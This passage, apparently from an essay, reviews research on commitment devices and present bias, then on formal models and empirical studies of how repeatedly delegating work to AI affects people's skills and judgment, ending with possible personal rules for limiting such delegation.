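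Among students with one list, 31% set an earlier deadline. Among those with three, 33% to 62% set one for the first list, depending on the session. The deadlines did not help. Students with three lists completed 47% of them with no intermediate deadlines, 41% with evenly spaced deadlines that the experimenters imposed, and 37% when they could set their own. The difference between 47% and 37% was statistically significant. With one list, students who could set a deadline did slightly better than those who couldn't, but the difference was not significant.

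The students had been much too confident. On average they put the chance of finishing all three lists at between 83% and 90%, but at most 38% in any group finished the third. A single mistake made a list invalid, and the software didn't show where the mistake was. Students often started close to the deadline and had no time to correct errors. Those who began a few hours before the deadline had a less than 50% chance of finishing, compared with 70% or more for those who began at least a week ahead.

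Of the students who gave up on the first list, 92% never tried the second, while 80% of those who finished the first also finished the second. This looks like Marlatt's effect, but the students who gave up might have dropped out without any loss of confidence. They had just learned how tedious the task was, and they described themselves as less organised and less punctual.

In an earlier study, published in 2002 by Dan Ariely and Klaus Wertenbroch, students with self-imposed deadlines did better than students with none. Bisin and Hyndman reanalysed the data from its first experiment and found no significant improvement in the papers that had the deadlines. Only the final grades, which included other work, were significantly better.

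Their own experiment also contains a hint that repeated tasks encourage self-control. They classified students as present-biased if their survey answers resembled those of students who set deadlines. These students finished later than the rest when they had one list, but were no slower when they had three, even without deadlines. A series of tasks may have led them to treat each one as a test of whether they would do the others, as a personal rule requires, but the experiment did not measure their thinking. The classification also assumes that students who want deadlines are present-biased, which is doubtful.

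### Why few people pay to be bound

*Private Paternalism, the Commitment Puzzle, and Model-Free Equilibrium* (Laibson, 2018) notes that nearly all the evidence of demand for commitment comes from devices that researchers designed, and that participants are rarely willing to pay for them. Laibson found only a few pure commitments on sale, such as software that blocks websites and alarm clocks that jump off the nightstand. But in an experiment by Frank Schilbach, many cycle-rickshaw drivers in India gave up money to receive payments that depended on being sober, and participants in the smartphone experiment were willing to give up money to keep their time limits.

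A simple example from Laibson helps explain the low demand for commitment. Effort of e lowers utility by e²/2 today and raises it by e tomorrow. Someone planning for a later day would choose e = 1, for a net gain of 1 − 1/2, or 0.5. When the day comes, a person with present bias β chooses e = β. With β at 0.89, the average for work among the Berkeley participants, the net gain is 0.494. Perfect commitment would increase it by only about 1%, so even someone who fully understood their own bias wouldn't pay much for it.

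Naive people would pay nothing for a commitment, because they expect to choose e = 1 anyway. In *Estimating present bias and sophistication over effort and money*, Cerrone, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026) measured how well people foresee their own bias. Over three days, online participants decided how many strings of characters to type at various rates of pay and predicted their later decisions. They received all the money on the third day, which let the economists separate bias about work from bias about money. Earlier experiments of this kind had to assume that the two biases were the same, and the new estimates suggest that this assumption made people look more self-aware than they were.

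Participants agreed to do 14% more typing when choosing for a future day than when choosing for the same day. Their estimated β for work was between 0.70 and 0.79, but their predictions implied they believed it was between 0.80 and 0.88. About three-quarters of them foresaw the direction of their bias. The main results come from 80 of the 138 people who started, after dropouts and exclusions for inconsistent answers. In the simplest comparison, the gap between predicted and actual bias was not statistically significant.

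People who recognize only part of their present bias want commitment much less than they would if they recognized all of it. In Laibson's example, the loss grows with the square of the bias, so someone with a β of 0.75 loses about 6% of what they could have had. If they believe their β is 0.84, they expect to lose less than 3%.

Partial awareness can also lead people to choose a commitment that is too weak. The drinker with a β of 0.5 values tonight's drink at 5 and tomorrow's clear morning at 4. If they believe their β is 0.6, they expect to value the morning at 4.8 and think an immediate fine of 0.3 will stop them. When the evening comes, the drink is still worth 4.7 after the fine, more than the morning's 4, so they drink and pay the fine. In a field study by Anett John, which Bisin and Hyndman describe, partially naive people were more likely to choose weak commitments on which they later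 defaulted.

Economists have often taken demand for commitment as a sign of self-knowledge. Mariana Carrera and colleagues (2022) tested this assumption on 1,248 gym members. They offered contracts under which members would lose money if they didn't go to the gym often enough and gain nothing extra if they did. Many accepted, and exercise rose. But about half of those who accepted a contract to go more often also accepted one to go less often. It is hard to see what weakness someone could be guarding against by accepting both. Some may have misunderstood the offer or valued it carelessly.

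People who accepted the contracts were hardly more present-biased, or more aware of their bias, than people who refused. When the researchers gave members information that made them more aware of their inconsistency, demand for the contracts fell, which would make sense if people had been signing up because they were too confident that they would go. The researchers estimated that the contracts left people worse off on average, even though they exercised more. High take-up alone is therefore poor evidence that people know what they need, although the pattern among the women in the Philippine savings experiment suggests that not all take-up comes from confusion.

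Laibson thinks people get most of their commitment without asking for it. Employers and universities impose deadlines, attendance requirements and progress reports, but seldom advertise them. People choose these places for the pay or the degree, and perhaps because others have done well there, and accept the restrictions that come with them. Naive people can benefit too, since they don't need to foresee their own lapses to take a job where others have prospered.

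### Commitment against flexibility

Even people who know themselves well may not want to be bound, because they can't foresee everything that will happen. A deadline may fall in a week with three exams, or a locked account may hold money they need for an urgent repair. In Bisin and Hyndman's experiment, a student with no present bias would never set a binding deadline, since it could only stop them from waiting for a quieter day.

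Manuel Amador, Iván Werning and George-Marios Angeletos (2006) studied this trade-off for someone who expects both to be tempted to spend and to learn later how much they really need to. Nobody else can verify the need, so a clause allowing extra spending in emergencies would also let the person spend on a whim. They worked out which options such a person should remove in advance. The best arrangement always includes a minimum level of saving, and under certain conditions on how needs vary, it requires nothing else. As long as the person saves the minimum, they can adjust their spending to each month's needs, but in the very worst months they can't spend as much as they should.

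A fine can sometimes preserve flexibility too. In the earlier example of five evenings, one of them a reunion where a drink is worth 12, someone who always refuses gets 40. Suppose the drinker with a β of 0.5 agrees to an immediate fine of 2 for every drink. On an ordinary evening the drink is now worth 3 to them and the morning 4, so they refuse. At the reunion the drink is worth 10, so they drink and pay the fine. They end up with 42, and nobody has to decide what counts as a reunion. But people who misjudge their own bias may set the wrong fine.

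Designers of apps that limit screen time face the same problem when they choose how strict to be. Lukoff, Rao and colleagues (2023), in *SwitchTube*, point out that users easily dismiss a warning with an "Ignore Limit" button, but often abandon software that blocks a site with no override. Total blocks can also prevent uses that people want. The researchers surveyed 606 American YouTube users and found that about half were trying to change how they used it or planned to within a month. Only about a third of the goals people gave were about watching less, while about half were about watching different things.

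Researchers built an app with one mode that opened on a search box and another that opened on recommendations. In a three-week trial, 46 people used each mode for a week and spent another week with a version that let them switch. They generally had a greater sense of control with the switchable version, and were more satisfied and closer to their goals. That version hardly bound them, since they could switch back whenever they liked. Its success suggests that some apparent weakness of will on YouTube comes from having to pass a page of recommendations to reach a tutorial.

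## Handing tasks to AI one at a time: three formal models

Delegation to AI means letting an AI system do all or part of a task that a person could have done. Suppose a junior analyst writes a short report every morning. If an AI system writes today's report, the analyst saves an hour, and one morning's lost practice makes no visible difference to how well they write, but a few hundred mornings of lost practice may make a large difference. As with smoking, each choice also affects the next one, because an analyst who has become worse at writing alone has more reason to delegate the next report.

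The analyst may not be making a mistake, because they might gladly give up some skill for a few hundred free hours if offered the whole exchange at once. The series adds up to a rejected total only if the analyst prefers each delegation, the delegations together change their later situation, and they would turn down the whole series. Whether they would turn it down depends partly on what they foresee when they delegate. In one of three models from 2026, the person foresees everything but finds a quick payoff hard to resist. In another, the person also foresees everything but doesn't have this difficulty. In the last, the person doesn't look ahead and delegates more whenever AI has been giving better results.

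### A shortcut within reach

In *Taking the Easy Way Out*, Fudenberg and Levine (2026) describe a junior researcher who chooses a project in each period. A short project pays 1 immediately if it succeeds. A successful long project pays in the next period, and its payoff, discounted to the present, is G > 1. Skilled researchers always succeed. Unskilled researchers succeed less often, but AI improves their chances. An unskilled researcher who works without AI, on either kind of project, can become skilled from the next period on, but one who uses AI stays unskilled.

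The researcher discounts exponentially, so they have no present bias in the sense of a β below 1. Self-control enters the model as a cost of passing up an immediate payoff:

cost = α × (best immediate payoff available − immediate payoff chosen)²

Here α measures how hard the researcher finds it to resist the best immediate payoff, which always comes from a short project. For an unskilled researcher, this payoff rises when AI becomes available, because the short project is now more likely to succeed. A researcher who never uses the AI still has to resist the higher payoff.

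Suppose that an unskilled researcher succeeds 50% of the time alone and 80% of the time with AI, and that G is 2 and α is 0.5. These numbers are invented, but the payoffs in the table follow from the model.

| | Short project alone | Long project alone | Short project with AI | Long project with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skilled | 1 | 1.5 | – | – |
| Unskilled, no AI available | 0.5 | 0.875 | – | – |
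| Unskilled, AI available | 0.455 | 0.68 | 0.8 | 1.28 |

An unskilled researcher who does a long project alone expects to gain 0.5 × 2 = 1. Without AI, they pass up an immediate payoff of 0.5 on average, which reduces the value of the work by 0.5 × 0.5² = 0.125, to 0.875. With AI available, they pass up 0.8, which reduces the value of the same work by 0.5 × 0.8² = 0.32, to 0.68.

If α were zero, AI could not make the researcher worse off, because working alone would be worth the same whether or not AI was available, and they would use AI only if they expected to gain. They might still stay unskilled permanently. Long projects with AI would be worth 1.6 every period, while learning would mean getting 1 in the first period and 2 in every later one. A researcher with a δ below 0.6 would prefer the AI, and that would be the right choice by their own standards.

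When α is 0.5 and G is still 2, the result depends on how patient the researcher is. The figures below are average present values, meaning the constant payoff per period that is worth the same as the whole discounted series.

- With δ at 0.9, the researcher works alone and becomes skilled. But the first project is less pleasant with AI available, so their average falls from 1.44 to 1.42, although they never use it.
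- With δ at 0.7, they use AI for every project and get 1.28. If AI had not existed, they would have become skilled and got 1.31.
- With δ at 0.5, they also use AI for every project and get 1.28. Without it they would have got only 1.19, so AI has made them better off.

The researcher with a δ of 0.7 prefers to use AI on every project, stays unskilled as a result, and would have given up access to it beforehand. Once AI is available, they are right to use it, because learning to work alone would bring them only 1.25. Deciding to hold out wouldn't help, because they lose so much by holding out, so they would need the AI to be out of reach.

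Fudenberg and Levine distinguish four ways in which AI can change what an unskilled researcher does. The table gives an example of each, with the same chances of success as before. G is 2 in the first three rows and 4 in the last.

| Effect | α | δ | Without AI | With AI | Average value without and with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blowing off | 0.5 | 0.7 | Does a long project alone and becomes skilled | Does long projects with AI and stays unskilled | 1.31, 1.28 |
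| Discouragement | 1.5 | 0.5 | Does a long project alone and becomes skilled | Does short projects with AI and stays unskilled | 0.81, 0.80 |
| Reversal | 1.5 | 0.9 | Does a long project alone and becomes skilled | Does a short project alone and becomes skilled | 0.96, 0.94 |
| Encouragement | 3.7 | 0.9 | Does long projects alone and stays unskilled | Does a short project alone and becomes skilled | 1.08, 0.92 |

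AI can reverse the researcher's choice of project even if they don't use it. The model assumes that the cost of self-control grows with the square of the immediate reward they pass up. The long project gives no immediate reward, so choosing it means passing up more, and the stronger temptation from AI raises its self-control cost by more than the short project's (0.585 against 0.135 in this example). If the cost grew only in proportion to the reward passed up, AI would add the same amount to both projects and their ranking would stay the same. The reversal therefore depends on the cost growing faster than that, which nobody has tested for AI use.

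Encouragement, the strangest of the four, is when AI leads a person to learn a skill they would otherwise have avoided. Skilled researchers always succeed at short projects, so short projects tempt them more than they tempt unskilled researchers. If resisting that temptation is hard enough, a person may prefer to stay unskilled so that short projects tempt them less. AI makes short projects attractive even to the unskilled, so they may as well learn. They end up with more skill and a lower average value than if AI had not existed. Probably few people would refuse to get better at their work for this reason.

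The model is also limited because the researcher must either hand over the whole project or not use AI at all. In a more general version, Fudenberg and Levine let skilled researchers use AI too and show that these researchers never do, but this result follows from the assumption that a skilled person succeeds more often alone. That assumption is doubtful for any task at which AI outperforms people with years of practice.

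The general version also allows skills to fade, which can make lasting reliance sensible. Suppose someone who works alone has a 50% chance of being skilled in the next period, whatever their skill now. If they succeed half the time when unskilled and every time when skilled, their long-run success rate is 75%, compared with 80% using AI. Even an extremely patient person with perfect self-control would then do best to use AI for everything, so heavy reliance alone doesn't show a self-control problem.

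### A lower end point that a person may accept

In *The Augmentation Trap*, Caosun and Aral (2026) leave out the cost of self-control and let a decision-maker choose what share of a worker's tasks to give to AI. Let S be the worker's skill, measured by what they produce without AI, and let u be the share of work that AI does, from 0 to 1. Then

output = (1 − u) × S + (a + c × S − g × u) × u

The first part is the worker's own contribution, and the rest comes from using AI. The parameter a is what the AI adds regardless of who uses it, c is how much more it adds when the user is skilled, and g lowers the benefit of each further bit of use, since people delegate the easiest tasks first. Caosun and Aral write β for c and δ for the discount rate, but those letters already stand for present bias and the discount factor, so this section uses c and r instead.

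Skill grows with practice and fades without it:

change in skill per year = m × (1 − u) × (F − S) − m × u × S

F is the worker's full potential, and m is the rate at which they learn and forget. If u stays the same, skill settles at F × (1 − u), so someone who gives half their work to AI ends up with half their potential skill.

Suppose a worker chooses for themselves and starts at full skill, with m at 0.3, r at 0.1, and F, a, c and g all at 1. Output simplifies to S + u − u². Without AI the worker produces 1. Using AI adds u − u² today, but each unit of use reduces skill at a rate of 0.3 a year. Losing a unit of skill lowers later output, though the loss shrinks as the skill recovers and counts for less the further off it is. The total loss is 1 / (0.3 + 0.1), or 2.5, so a unit of use lowers later output by 0.3 × 2.5, or 0.75. The worker should delegate more until the extra gain today,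 1 − 2u, falls to 0.75. This happens when u is 0.125, meaning they give an eighth of their work to AI.

Their output jumps to about 1.11, then falls as their skill fades. After about seven years it drops below 1, the level they produced before using AI, and it settles near 0.98.

A fully informed person may accept this lower end point, so it isn't enough to show that anyone has made a mistake. Discounted at 10% a year, the whole series is worth 10.16 with AI and 10 without it, because the good years come first. The worker discounts exponentially, so their preferences don't reverse. In year ten, with output already below where it started, they would still give an eighth of their work to AI. They might wish they had their old skill back, but that resembles Massimo wishing after his massage that he had waited.

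The result depends on discounting. With these numbers, someone who gave the future its full weight would never use the AI. At a discount rate of 10%, output ends up lower only if a is between 0.75 and 1.25. Below that range, the worker doesn't use the AI. Above it, they use it and end up producing more than before.

### How the trap closes

Caosun and Aral use "trap" only for cases in which the worker would have been better off overall if nobody had adopted AI, counting the good early years and discounting at the worker's own rate. A worker who chooses how much to use AI can't fall into this trap, because they could always have chosen not to use it. For the same reason, AI can't harm Fudenberg and Levine's researcher when α is zero.

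The trap requires a decision-maker whose goals differ from the worker's, such as a manager with a shorter horizon. In one of Caosun and Aral's examples, a manager who expects to stay for three years gives 26% of the work to AI, while a worker planning a ten-year career would have chosen 14%. The worker's skill settles at 0.75 instead of 0.86. In the worked case above, a manager who discounts at 33% a year would also choose about 26%. The series is then worth 9.97 at the worker's rate of 10%, slightly less than the 10 the worker would have had without AI. Any manager who discounts at more than 30% a year puts this worker in the trap.

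The manager may also ignore what skill is worth to the worker outside the job, such as when the worker wants to change employers or work on their own project. Suppose the manager is as patient as the worker and gives an eighth of the work to AI. The worker would be better off without AI if a unit of skill is worth more than about a sixth as much to them outside the job as in it.

A present-biased person is in some ways like a short-sighted manager of their own work. This comparison is an inference from the paper, which doesn't model present bias. Caosun and Aral do mention that the conflict can lie within one worker, when pressure to win promotion soon leads that worker to delegate more than is good for their long-term development.

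Their equations make it easy to add. A worker with present bias counts the later cost of a unit of use as β × 0.75 instead of 0.75, so they choose

u = (1 − 0.75 × β) / 2

With β at 0.89, the Berkeley average for work, the worker delegates about 17% of their work to AI instead of 12.5%. The whole series is worth 10.14, still better than not using AI. AI leaves the worker worse off only if β is below two-thirds. At 0.5, they delegate 31% and the series is worth 9.80. They would prefer each delegation when making it, but would have turned down the whole series in advance. Foreseeing their own reversals would not help, because in this example a unit of skill is worth the same to them however much they delegate later.

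*Cognitive Delegation in Childhood* (Wei and Zhou, 2026) assumes present bias. The decision-maker in its model is a child who builds knowledge, discipline and judgment through effort but can now use AI to produce schoolwork without doing the thinking.

Caosun and Aral acknowledge that their model leaves out ways AI could build skill. Someone who stops writing routine code may lose fluency but get better at designing systems or judging what the AI produces. If those abilities are useful and lasting, the worker could gain overall even as the old skill fades.

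They also claim that when AI mostly replaces skill, workers can split permanently into two groups. Experienced workers practise until they reach their full potential, while less experienced workers delegate everything and end up with no skill. In their example, though, a fully informed worker who looked ahead would start practising rather than delegate everything. A worker at full potential produces 5 without AI, while someone with no skill who delegates everything produces 1.5. Discounted at 10% a year, delegating everything for good is worth 15 to the unskilled worker, while giving up AI and learning from scratch is worth 25, even at the slow rate of learning in the example.

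### Reliance that follows results

In Huang and Vishnoi (2026), *Path Dependence under Adaptive AI Delegation*, a learner faces many similar tasks, does some alone and gives the rest to AI, and gets feedback on both. They delegate more when AI has been doing better than they have, and less when it has been doing worse. This resembles melioration, since they respond to what works better now and ignore how delegating changes what they will be able to do later.

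In this model, skill S runs from 0 to 1, where 1 is perfect, and u is again the share of tasks that the learner delegates. The AI's skill is q. Work done with a given level of skill has a loss of (1 − skill)², so a lower loss is better. The two equations are

change in S = S × (1 − S) × [(1 − u) × (1 − S) − w × u × S]

change in u = v × u × (1 − u) × [(1 − S)² − (1 − q)²]

In the first equation, practice raises skill, and does so faster when the learner still makes large errors. Delegation lowers skill at a rate that depends on w. In the second equation, reliance grows as long as the AI's loss is lower than the learner's, at a rate that depends on v. The factors outside the square brackets keep S and u between 0 and 1.

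If the learner always delegated the same share of tasks, their skill would settle at the same level wherever they started. If they instead adjust how much they delegate in response to results, there are two stable outcomes, and their starting point determines which one they reach. They end up either fully skilled and delegating nothing, or with no skill and delegating everything.

Suppose the AI's skill is 0.5, w is 2 and v is 3. Two learners also start with a skill of 0.5, so their work is as good as the AI's. One starts by delegating 30% of tasks and the other 36%. The first learner gains slightly more skill from practice than they lose from forgetting. They see that their work is now better than the AI's, so they delegate less, get more practice and end up fully skilled. The second learner forgets slightly more than they gain from practice. They see that the AI now does better, so they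 delegate more, until they have no skill left. For learners who start with this skill, the boundary between the two outcomes is one-third of tasks.

The boundary rises with skill, so a beginner crosses it at a lower level of delegation than an expert does. But any expert whose skill isn't perfect will still lose it if they start out delegating enough.

Huang and Vishnoi prove that better AI can only lower the boundary, so more starting points lead to the low-skill outcome. If the AI's skill rises from 0.5 to 0.8, the learner who delegated 30% of tasks and would have become fully skilled now loses their skill instead. At first they still improve, but the AI does better work than they do, so they delegate more, and soon they are practising too little to keep improving. To reverse this, they would have to outperform the AI, which now means reaching a skill of 0.8. Even a learner who started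 with a skill of 0.8 would have to begin by delegating less than about 11% of tasks to avoid the low-skill outcome.

The learner can also take longer to notice that anything is wrong when the AI is more skilled. Delegating to an AI more skilled than the learner has an advantage at first, but that advantage ends no later than when the learner would have caught up with the AI through unaided practice. A learner who starts with a skill of 0.4 would take about 0.7 units of the model's time to catch up with an AI at 0.5, and about 5.1 units to catch up with one at 0.8.

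A larger low-skill region doesn't necessarily mean more harm. A learner who delegates everything gets the AI's results, so their loss is 0.25 if the AI's skill is 0.5, but only 0.04 if it is 0.8. The learner's own skill is gone in both cases, but this matters less with the better AI, as long as it remains available. The model also assumes that anyone who practises without AI eventually becomes perfect, and so overtakes any imperfect AI. If people's skill had a ceiling below the AI's, unaided practice would never bring better results than delegating.

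Huang and Vishnoi tested several variations and found two stable outcomes in nearly all of them, although they relied on simulations for some. In one variation, the learner also learns from the AI's answers. If the AI's skill is 0.5 and this learning is half as strong as forgetting, the learner's skill in the worse outcome settles at about 0.17 instead of 0. Another adds a penalty to each delegation, which could represent a learner who considers their own later skill or an institution that makes delegating less convenient. A penalty of 0.21 makes an AI with a skill of 0.8 look no better to the learner than one with a skill of 0.5. The learner who starts by delegating 30% then becomes fully skilled again.

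People may also split into skilled and unskilled groups when they choose their own effort. *Human-AI Productivity Paradoxes* (Aouad, Lykouris and Zhong, 2026) models people who choose the effort that suits them best when AI helps them. In this model, more help can lower productivity, either because skill depends on what people do or because the AI is unreliable, and skills polarise under some conditions.

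### Which totals the person would reject

Of the three main models, only Fudenberg and Levine's can meet all three conditions without extra assumptions, and it does so only for some parameter values. The researchers with δ values of 0.7 and 0.5 both delegate everything and stay unskilled, so an observer who saw only their work could not tell them apart. But the researcher with a δ of 0.7 would have given up access to AI beforehand, while the other is glad to have it.

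In Caosun and Aral's model, a worker who chooses for themselves doesn't meet the third condition, because they would accept the whole series. A worker whose manager chooses for them may reject the total, but did not make the choices that produced it. A worker with strong enough present bias would meet all three conditions, but Caosun and Aral do not assume such a bias.

Huang and Vishnoi's learner meets the second condition, and also meets the first if delegating whatever the AI does better counts as preferring to delegate it. Their model doesn't specify how much the learner cares about later results compared with present ones, so it leaves the third condition open. A learner who cared enough about the future and compared both paths side by side would choose practice, since unaided work eventually gives better results and keeps doing so. A learner who mainly needed good results this month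 might choose the AI.

None of the three models is calibrated to real users. Fudenberg and Levine call their basic model highly stylised and do not fit it to data. Caosun and Aral use illustrative numbers, and note that nobody can directly observe how much an AI adds by itself or how much more it adds when a skilled person uses it. Huang and Vishnoi explain how researchers could estimate their model from records of repeated tasks, but demonstrate the method only on made-up data for four periods of 50 tasks each. The boundary at one-third of tasks therefore cannot be used to judge how much anyone can safely delegate.

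The models show that researchers would need to measure skill separately from finished work, because AI may have done much of that work and people choose which tasks to do alone. Huang and Vishnoi recommend testing people repeatedly over time on randomly chosen tasks without AI, while recording how much they delegate.

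## What is known about the effects of delegation, and which rules might help

Huang and Vishnoi recommend testing people without AI, and several researchers have done this, mostly after a single session. Others have studied why people delegate or what they say about it afterwards. None of the studies below follows the same people from their first preference for delegating, through a measured loss of skill, to their judgment of the whole series of choices. The argument that repeated delegation leads people to a result they would reject therefore relies on combining evidence from different groups.

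### Less effort, but not always less time

*Cognitive offloading and the speedup illusion in human-AI interaction* (Yu, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) tested whether people know how much time AI saves them. In the study, 401 American adults predicted how long each of 24 short tasks, such as naming ten Olympic medallists or summarising a long article, would take them alone and with AI. Another 836 people did the tasks, either alone or with GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024.

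People expected AI to save them about 69 seconds per task. On average, they accurately predicted how long tasks would take them alone, but tasks with AI took almost a minute longer than they had predicted. AI saved about 26 seconds on the harder tasks and made no clear difference on the easy ones. The model took about three seconds to answer, and people spent the rest of the time writing the prompt and reading and using the reply. On one logic problem, people expected AI to save them over two minutes, but it made them nearly two minutes slower.

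They did find the work easier with AI, by 0.61 points on a seven-point scale of effort, and Yu and colleagues suggest that people may mistake ease for speed. People who delegate to avoid effort get what they want, but those who delegate an easy task to save time may be giving up practice without saving any time. Seeing how long the task takes with and without AI might be enough to change their minds. Because different people made the predictions and did the tasks, the experiment can't show whether individuals would correct their predictions after trying the tasks themselves.

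There is some evidence that people can misjudge whether delegating work to AI saves them time. *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (Contractor and Reyes, 2026) cites a 2025 study by Joel Becker and colleagues, in which experienced software developers expected AI tools to make them 24% faster. Just after doing the work, they believed the tools had made them about 20% faster, but they had taken 19% longer. Newer tools may well save time.

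People can also approve of a conversation that weakens their judgment. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) used AI classifiers to search 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's assistant Claude for the risk that users would form false beliefs, adopt the assistant's moral judgments as their own, or act against their values. Severe cases of the most common risk, forming false beliefs, made up fewer than one in a thousand conversations.

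The researchers, two of whom work at Anthropic, also examined over 500,000 conversations that users had rated. Conversations with a moderate or severe risk of any of the three kinds got a higher share of thumbs-up ratings than average. This suggests that users don't generally notice or mind the risk at the time, but only some users leave ratings, and nobody knows how these users would have rated a more careful answer.

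When the conversation showed that the harm had already happened, ratings were well below average for users who had acted against their values on the assistant's advice, often because they had already expressed regret. But ratings stayed above average for users who had come to believe something false, presumably because they didn't know it was false.

### What happens to understanding and skill

In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (2026), Judy Hanwen Shen and Alex Tamkin studied 52 developers learning an unfamiliar programming library, some with AI assistance and some without. *The Comprehension Gap in LLM-Assisted Software Development* (Oertel, Klünder and Hebig, 2026) reports that those with AI scored lower on a later comprehension quiz, especially if they had delegated the writing of code. This is good evidence that AI can reduce what people learn from a task. The evidence that delegating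 more reduces learning further is weaker, because the AI users who delegated most may have been less interested or less able from the start. The developers were also learning a new skill, whereas the analyst already knows how to write a report.

Oertel and colleagues tested how well people understood code they had just produced. Their 35 participants, who included students and professional developers, each wrote one short piece of code themselves and produced another with an AI chatbot. The experimenter then planted errors in both. On average, participants finished the search 20% faster in the code they had written themselves and found 11% more of the errors. Producing code with AI had taken them significantly less time, so they gained speed but lost some understanding, which could be acceptable for code that nobody will need to change.

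These experiments lasted one session, but the analyst's problem builds up over hundreds of mornings. In *From Future of Work to Future of Workers*, Ehsan, McNutt and colleagues (2026) followed 42 cancer-care staff for a year after their hospital group introduced an AI system that proposes radiation treatment plans. Planning became 15% faster. Dosimetrists design these plans, and early on one of them often stopped after one or two candidates, where she would previously have made three or four. By the ninth month, at least three of the seven dosimetrists said they had become slower at planning by hand. A senior doctor also described their own intuition as "rusting".

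A couple of dosimetrists then made a plan without the system during a workshop, and took longer than they used to. The exercise was informal and had no comparison group, and the other evidence of lost skill is self-reported. The researchers had also added a display showing who had changed earlier plans and why, to discourage staff from accepting the system's suggestions too readily. Staff might have lost more skill without it. The study makes gradual skill loss plausible and describes how staff might experience it, but doesn't measure how much skill anyone lost.

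Another medical study used objective measurements but has drawn strong criticism. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (Margondai, Rader and colleagues, 2026) describes how Budzyń and colleagues compared colonoscopies done without AI before and after clinics began to use AI routinely. The share in which doctors found an adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, fell from 28.4% to 22.4%. But the patients in the two periods differed in ways that affect this rate, only 19 doctors took part, and the number of adenomas per colonoscopy did not fall significantly.

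Another assumption in the formal models is that people who lose skill then delegate more. Oertel and colleagues cite a survey of 299 science and engineering students, in which those who routinely used AI and trusted it reported less reflection and critical thinking. The researchers who ran the survey propose that delegation and weaker skills reinforce each other. That is plausible, but students who reflect less may already have been more inclined to use AI.

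### AI use that leaves people knowing more

Contractor and Reyes found that AI helped students learn. They gave 210 American undergraduates up to 35 minutes to study an unfamiliar topic, such as gene editing, and write an essay about it. In half the sessions, students were allowed to use AI and were given an ordinary ChatGPT account. Everyone then took a test without AI. Students who had been allowed AI got about 6 percentage points more of the answers right, a difference of 0.25 standard deviations. On a longer test a week later, the difference was 0.27 standard deviations.

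The immediate test had only five questions, and students from the AI sessions broke the test rules more often, which could have raised their scores. Rule-breaking could explain the gap a week later only if they broke the rules again. A week is short compared with a degree or a career. The result still counts against any general claim that people learn less when they use a chatbot.

How the students used the chatbot may explain why their results differed from those of Shen and Tamkin's developers. Of the students allowed to use AI, 44% used it to explain difficult ideas and only 16% used it to draft their answers. As a group, they spent 10% less time drafting and more time reading and looking things up. Contractor and Reyes warn that the overall effect on learning could still be negative if students mostly use AI to avoid thinking in their other work.

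*Metacognitive Scaffolds Create Productive Friction for AI-Assisted Knowledge Work* (Kewenig, Tankelevitch and colleagues, 2026) reviews other research with a similar pattern. In large field studies, students did better while they had AI but worse once they lost it, for example in closed-book exams. Adding guardrails to the AI removed the harm in at least one case. In another experiment, people who practised writing cover letters with a tool that showed them good AI-written examples put in less effort during practice, but later wrote better letters unaided than people who had received feedback from human editors.

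Calculators are the obvious precedent for delegating mental work to a machine. Margondai and colleagues cite two meta-analyses, of 79 and 54 classroom studies, which found that using calculators improved students' operational and problem-solving skills. People had good reasons to expect the opposite, so it isn't safe to assume that a skill will decline whenever a machine can do the work.

But a calculator leaves the student to decide what to calculate, while a chatbot can take over the whole problem. A teacher can also decide when students put their calculators away, so the students don't have to make that choice themselves. Margondai and colleagues regard the idea that AI will break the pattern as a hypothesis with only early and limited support. The experiments so far suggest that whether it does depends on which part of the work people hand over.

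### Would people turn down the whole series?

Even if a study measured a loss of skill, the analyst might still accept that loss in return for the free hours. To find out, a researcher would have to describe both and offer them as a single choice before the analyst first delegates. None of the studies described here did this.

The closest evidence is about regret. Sharma and colleagues found about 50 cases in which users had sent messages that the assistant had drafted or coached, mostly to partners, former partners or relatives. Many regretted it immediately and made remarks such as "I should have listened to my own intuition". These users regretted particular messages, often after a bad reply, and might have been glad of the assistant's help with others. The researchers could see regret only if a user returned to the same conversation to express it, so the small number of cases is weak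 evidence of how common regret is.

In the same study, some heavily dependent users kept returning to the assistant after saying they meant to act independently. This looks more like the drinker's broken resolutions, but the conversations don't show whether these users would have given up the assistant altogether. Some were in a crisis and had little other support.

The cancer specialists went further and asked for protected time to practise planning by hand. An administrator doubted that anyone would agree to this when the system made planning 15% faster. The specialists had not chosen the system themselves, so their complaint is closer to that of Caosun and Aral's worker, whose manager decides how much to delegate.

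Researchers could measure demand for limits on AI use much as Allcott and colleagues did for phones, but they would need to interpret the answers carefully, as with the gym contracts.

A person who has let an assistant make their moral judgments for years may evaluate those judgments using values the assistant helped to form, a problem that the drink example does not raise. Their approval of the result is then weak evidence that they would have accepted it beforehand. This is another reason to ask people before they start delegating.

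### Rules for the analyst

Suppose writing this morning's report would take the analyst 60 units of effort, and delegating it would later lose them skill worth 65 units. With a β of 0.89, the Berkeley average for work, the later loss counts as about 58, so they delegate. If they had chosen the evening before, they would have decided to write. They would also decide to write if they chose for two mornings together, because the effort would count as 113 and the lost skill as 116.

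With these numbers, such rules change the choice only if the later loss is between 60 and about 67. Below 60, the analyst is right to delegate, and above 67 they would write the report without a rule. The range is wider for people with a stronger present bias and for people who overlook part of the later loss, though the latter first need to learn what they are losing.

A rule based on the type of task might let the analyst use AI for formatting and background reading but require them to write the argument alone. The experiments on learning give some support for distinguishing between asking for an explanation and asking for a finished product, but they did not test whether people can keep to that distinction. An analyst who asks for an explanation can easily go on to ask for an example, which may be good enough to paste in. "No AI text in the recommendations" would therefore be easier to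 check than "use AI only to learn". The cancer specialists proposed a similar rule for their whole department, a list of decisions that nobody should automate.

Another possible rule is to try first and ask the AI afterwards. Kewenig and colleagues cite an experiment in which some students had to produce their own ideas before consulting a chatbot. They had no immediate advantage but gained the most on a later task without AI. Kewenig and colleagues also cite research in which people who had enough time thought more critically and remembered more if they started work without a chatbot. These studies tested an imposed order of work. A person who follows the rule alone decides what counts as trying, and on a busy morning one sentence may seem enough. The analyst could require a complete rough draft, which would make the rule less open to interpretation.

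A rule to work unaided regularly has the clearest boundary, especially if it sets a fixed day. One of the cancer specialists made at least one plan a week without the system, and another did one session of outlining by hand. They said this maintained their skills, but nobody compared them with colleagues who had no such rule. Once a week may be too little. In Caosun and Aral's model, an analyst who writes one report in five alone would keep only a fifth of their potential skill. That figure comes from an assumed equation and might be far too pessimistic for a well-established skill.

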